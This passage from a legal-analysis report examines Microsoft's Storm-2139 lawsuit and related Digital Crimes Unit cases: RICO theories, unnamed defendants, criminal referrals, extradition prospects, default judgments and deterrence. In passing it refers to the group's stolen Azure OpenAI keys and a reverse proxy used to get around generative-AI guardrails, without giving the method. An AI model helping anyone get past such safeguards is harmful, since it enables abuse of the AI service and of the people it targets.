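The DCU continued to use RICO against criminal services and their customers. In May 2026 it made public a suit in New York over Fox Tempest, a service that allegedly obtained software certificates by fraud and used them to make malicious programs look trustworthy. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says the company also named Vanilla Tempest, a ransomware group that used the service, as a co-conspirator.

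The judge granted a preliminary injunction on 22 May and found that Microsoft was likely to succeed on its statutory and common-law claims, including RICO, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. The finding is provisional, but it gives Microsoft some support for treating sellers and buyers as parts of one enterprise. The alleged facts were also stronger than in the Virginia case. Fox Tempest had operated since May 2025 and, according to Microsoft, charged customers thousands of dollars and brought in millions.

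The Amadey-StealC suit, filed in Florida in June 2026, is closer to the problem of the two groups. Criminals use Amadey to get into computers and StealC to steal passwords from them. Different people developed the two programs, but Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes them as parts of a single conspiracy because they relied on the same infrastructure. Microsoft calls this an "expanded use" of RICO and acknowledges that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly". ITPro's *'This operation marked a shift in strategy'* also calls it a broader use of the law.

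If courts accept that theory, Microsoft could argue that Storm-2139 was one enterprise even if its makers and sellers had little contact. It would still have to show that they depended on the same infrastructure. Shared servers are better evidence of a working relationship than shared code, because people can copy code without dealing with its author.

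## The unnamed Americans, the criminal referrals and the outcome so far

Microsoft is no longer suing Doe 2, whom it counts as a member of the alleged enterprise. Doe 2 lives in Illinois and allegedly had access to the reverse proxy. Microsoft told the court that it had learned who Doe 2 was and had dismissed its claims without prejudice, which means it can bring them again. It wanted to avoid "potential entanglements" if civil and criminal cases went ahead at the same time.

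In its announcement that day, Microsoft said it had identified two people, one in Illinois and one in Florida. It withheld both names "to avoid interfering with potential criminal investigations". *Microsoft Outs Hackers Behind Tools to Bypass Generative AI Guardrails* (Bass, 2025) left out the word "potential", which makes it sound as though investigations had begun, although Microsoft did not say that they had.

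Microsoft was probably not suing the Florida resident in February 2025. The complaint does not place anyone in Florida, and Microsoft told the court that it was uncertain of the Doe defendants' real names, whereas it had already identified this person. It also had the same reason to keep this person out of the lawsuit as it had for Doe 2. If everyone in the announcement was among the original ten Does, as The Record reported, the Florida resident could in theory be one of Does 4 to 7, whose countries Microsoft does not give. Microsoft has not said whether it ever sued this person or what the person allegedly did.

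### How a lawsuit can get in the way of a prosecution

If Microsoft had kept Doe 2 in the case, its lawyers could have demanded documents and questioned Doe 2 under oath, and prosecutors could later have used the answers. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. But in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a civil court may count a party's silence against them, which a criminal jury may not do. Doe 2 might have had to choose between damaging their defence in the lawsuit by staying silent and helping a possible prosecution by answering.

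Defendants in this position often ask the judge to pause the civil case, and judges are most willing to agree once prosecutors have brought charges. A pause could have delayed Microsoft's claims against everyone else.

Lawsuits can also cause problems for prosecutors. Each side in a civil case can question the other's witnesses at length before trial, which defendants in federal criminal cases can rarely do. Doe 2's lawyers could have used the lawsuit to question Microsoft's investigators, who would probably be witnesses in any prosecution, and to find out how strong the evidence was.

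Secrecy is a weaker explanation for leaving the Americans unnamed. Naming suspects can prompt them to delete files or move money, but Microsoft revealed in a public document that it had identified a person in Illinois with access to a particular piece of software, and that person could probably recognise themselves from the description.

These concerns also help explain why Microsoft was willing to name the other four. American police cannot simply arrest someone in Iran or Vietnam, so alerting a suspect there does less harm to an investigation. The argument is weaker for Krysiak, who appears to live in the United Kingdom, whose police work closely with American investigators. Microsoft has not explained why it treated a suspect in Britain differently from one in Illinois.

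Microsoft can still list Doe 2 as a member of the enterprise, because a RICO plaintiff does not have to sue every member. Doe 2 is therefore accused in a public document without a chance to respond in court, although Microsoft limited the harm by withholding the name. Even though Microsoft dropped its claims against Doe 2, any remaining defendant who fought the case could demand Doe 2's testimony, and Doe 2 would again have to decide whether to talk.

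Microsoft has limited time to sue Doe 2 again. A plaintiff must bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024 and says the misuse continued until at least September, so it has probably lost that claim unless the two sides agreed to extend the deadline. It has three years for the copyright claims and four for RICO. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge the federal crimes Microsoft alleges, which gives them until 2029.

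### The referrals Microsoft said it was preparing

In February 2025, Microsoft wrote that it "is preparing" criminal referrals to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The statement doesn't show that Microsoft sent any, or that any police force or prosecutor accepted one. Microsoft did not say which countries would receive them or which suspects they would cover. Its later summary of the case, in its catalogue of DCU operations, does not mention referrals.

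American prosecutors would probably have to build a case on the stolen keys rather than the images. Congress made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, but the Constitution bars prosecutors from applying that law to images published in 2024. Charges of computer fraud, wire fraud or access device fraud would not depend on what the images showed.

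For a referral to bring someone from abroad to the United States, prosecutors would first have to charge the person. The US government would then have to ask the other country to extradite them, because Microsoft cannot make that request.

The prospects of prosecution are best in the United Kingdom, which has an extradition treaty with the United States and its own law against unauthorised access to computers. In 2018, however, the High Court in London refused to extradite Lauri Love to the United States on hacking charges, partly because of his health and partly because he could be tried in Britain. British prosecutors could also prosecute a suspect themselves.

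Microsoft could also sue in Britain. In January 2026 it acted against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to fraudsters. Stewarts' *Fraud as a service* describes this as Microsoft's first civil action in the UK and says it led to the seizure of two domains hosted there. A British lawsuit might be more useful against Krysiak than a default judgment from Virginia. English courts generally will not enforce a foreign judgment against someone who was outside the foreign country and took no part in the case. A 1980 statute also stops them from enforcing multiplied damages, such as the triple damages available under RICO.

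Extradition from Hong Kong is unlikely because the United States and Hong Kong halted their extradition arrangement in 2020. Hong Kong also suspended their agreement on sharing evidence. Vietnam has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law forbids handing over Vietnamese citizens, though Microsoft gives only Tấn's apparent place of residence, not nationality. In both places, prosecution after a referral would depend on the local authorities.

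Iran has neither an extradition treaty nor diplomatic relations with the United States, but American prosecutors still charge people there. Law360's *Feds Bring New Charges Over $3.4B Iran-Backed Cybertheft* covers new charges in Manhattan against Iranians accused of state-backed hacking of companies, government agencies and universities. Such charges make travel risky for the accused, because a third country may arrest them. But prosecutors have much stronger reasons to pursue a state-backed operation of that size than the alleged misuse of an image generator, and Microsoft does not accuse Yadegarnia of working for a government.

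### The case after February 2025

Microsoft's amended complaint is headed "[PROPOSED]", and its filing number shows that it was attached to another document. Lawyers commonly submit a draft this way when they need the judge's permission to amend. Federal judges are supposed to give permission freely, and nobody is known to have appeared for the defendants to object.

The court probably accepted the amended complaint. The case title on Law360's docket page omits Doe 3, an apparent mistake that also appears in the amended complaint, so somebody seems to have taken the wording from there. But Law360's title also leaves out the four named defendants, and a clerk could have changed the title before the judge ruled. Only the court's own docket could confirm that the judge accepted the amendment.

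Web searches on 6 December 2026, using the case number, the title and some of the defendants' names, found no ruling on the amended complaint, no record that Microsoft had served the defendants, and no default, final judgment or dismissal of the whole case. A more limited news search found no arrests or charges. Any of these events may still have happened, because many federal court filings never appear outside the courts' paid database, and prosecutors can keep charges sealed until they make an arrest.

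If the case is still open, Microsoft must formally notify (serve) the defendants. In the 2026 Amadey-StealC case, the court allowed Microsoft to do this electronically, including through a public web page. Under the notice in that case, the court may enter judgment against defendants who do not respond within 21 days. The searches found no similar page for Storm-2139.

If the defendants don't appear in court, the case will most likely end in a default judgment. Microsoft won one in 2024 against three people in Vietnam who ran Storm-1152, a business that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. They never responded to notices sent by email and posted on a website. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which Judge Paul Engelmayer signed on 29 August 2024, the court found that they had violated RICO and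 permanently banned them from continuing. It did not set an amount of damages.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia has also granted Microsoft a default judgment. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), Microsoft requested the judgment in October 2013 against one named operator of a network of infected computers. A magistrate judge recommended granting it, nobody objected, and the court granted it in April 2014.

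A court can cancel a default. Google sued two named people over another such network, and the court clerk entered a default in February 2022 after they failed to respond. According to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*, the judge cancelled the default when they appeared and argued that Google had not served them and that the court had no authority over them. Google later won after they failed to cooperate with discovery.

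A default judgment would settle less about Storm-2139 than a trial would. The judge would have to check that the court had jurisdiction and that the allegations supported the claims, but would generally accept the factual allegations as true because nobody had denied them. No defence lawyer would question how Microsoft matched the aliases to real people.

### Arrests and sentences in other DCU cases

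Two of the DCU's other cases have gone further. In September 2025, Microsoft used an order from a federal court in New York to seize 338 websites connected to RaccoonO365, a service that helped criminals steal Microsoft 365 passwords (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says in its catalogue that investigations with international partners led to arrests in Nigeria that December.

The Fake ONNX case is a closer comparison because Microsoft brought it in the same Virginia court, a month before the Storm-2139 suit. The defendants allegedly sold phishing kits that let buyers with little technical skill set up fake sign-in pages. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell and Moring Represents Microsoft, LF Projects*, the court unsealed a restraining order against Abanoub Nady and a group of unnamed defendants. Microsoft reports that in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced Nady and other members of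 the group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000.

The Egyptian sentences show that a foreign country can punish people Microsoft has sued in Virginia without extraditing them to the United States. Microsoft does not say how much its lawsuits contributed to the Egyptian and Nigerian cases, and the authorities there may have had their own investigations. The Nigerian outcome is less certain because it involves an arrest rather than a conviction.

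In its catalogue entry for FizzDogg, Microsoft describes a seizure but no arrest, charge or judgment. The company does add such news to older entries. For example, it added the 2026 Egyptian sentences to the neighboring entry, dated November 2024. The catalogue includes cases up to June 2026, so Microsoft probably had no arrests in the Storm-2139 case that it could announce by then.

The entry for Storm-1152 does not mention arrests either, although Microsoft had named the three defendants in Vietnam and won a judgment against them. This makes an arrest seem less likely to follow any referral about Tấn.

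### Whether the lawsuit deterred anyone

Microsoft argued in February 2025 that the seizure and the lawsuit had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the network's members, citing their reaction to the unsealing. Some members sent messages blaming others, which shows they were worried about getting caught, but worried people may just become more careful or move to another service. Microsoft's evidence even included the unverified email, received by its lawyers weeks after the seizure, that accused Drago of selling Azure access.

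On the day Microsoft announced this success, it also warned the court that the defendants would probably resume once they had new keys. Its lawyers had reason to stress the danger, because a plaintiff has to show a future threat to get an injunction. Still, if the defendants were ready to resume, they had stopped because they lacked keys rather than because they feared Microsoft.

In the Storm-1152 case, Microsoft's seizure of the group's infrastructure disrupted its business but did not deter the defendants. Microsoft says the seizure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. But in July 2024, Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), announced that it had obtained a second injunction after the defendants violated the first.

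Microsoft has not published a comparable figure for Storm-2139. It could compare how many stolen Azure OpenAI keys it cancelled before and after the lawsuit, although a drop might also result from better security or from customers switching to other sign-in methods.

Thieves were still targeting AI credentials in 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) described attacks on AI gateways, programs that connect an organisation's software to AI models and often store the keys for several services. The attackers collected credentials and also used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. These attacks suggest that naming four people in 2025 did not frighten thieves away from AI services in general, though thefts might have been more common without the lawsuit. They do not show whether anyone in Storm-2139 went back to selling access.
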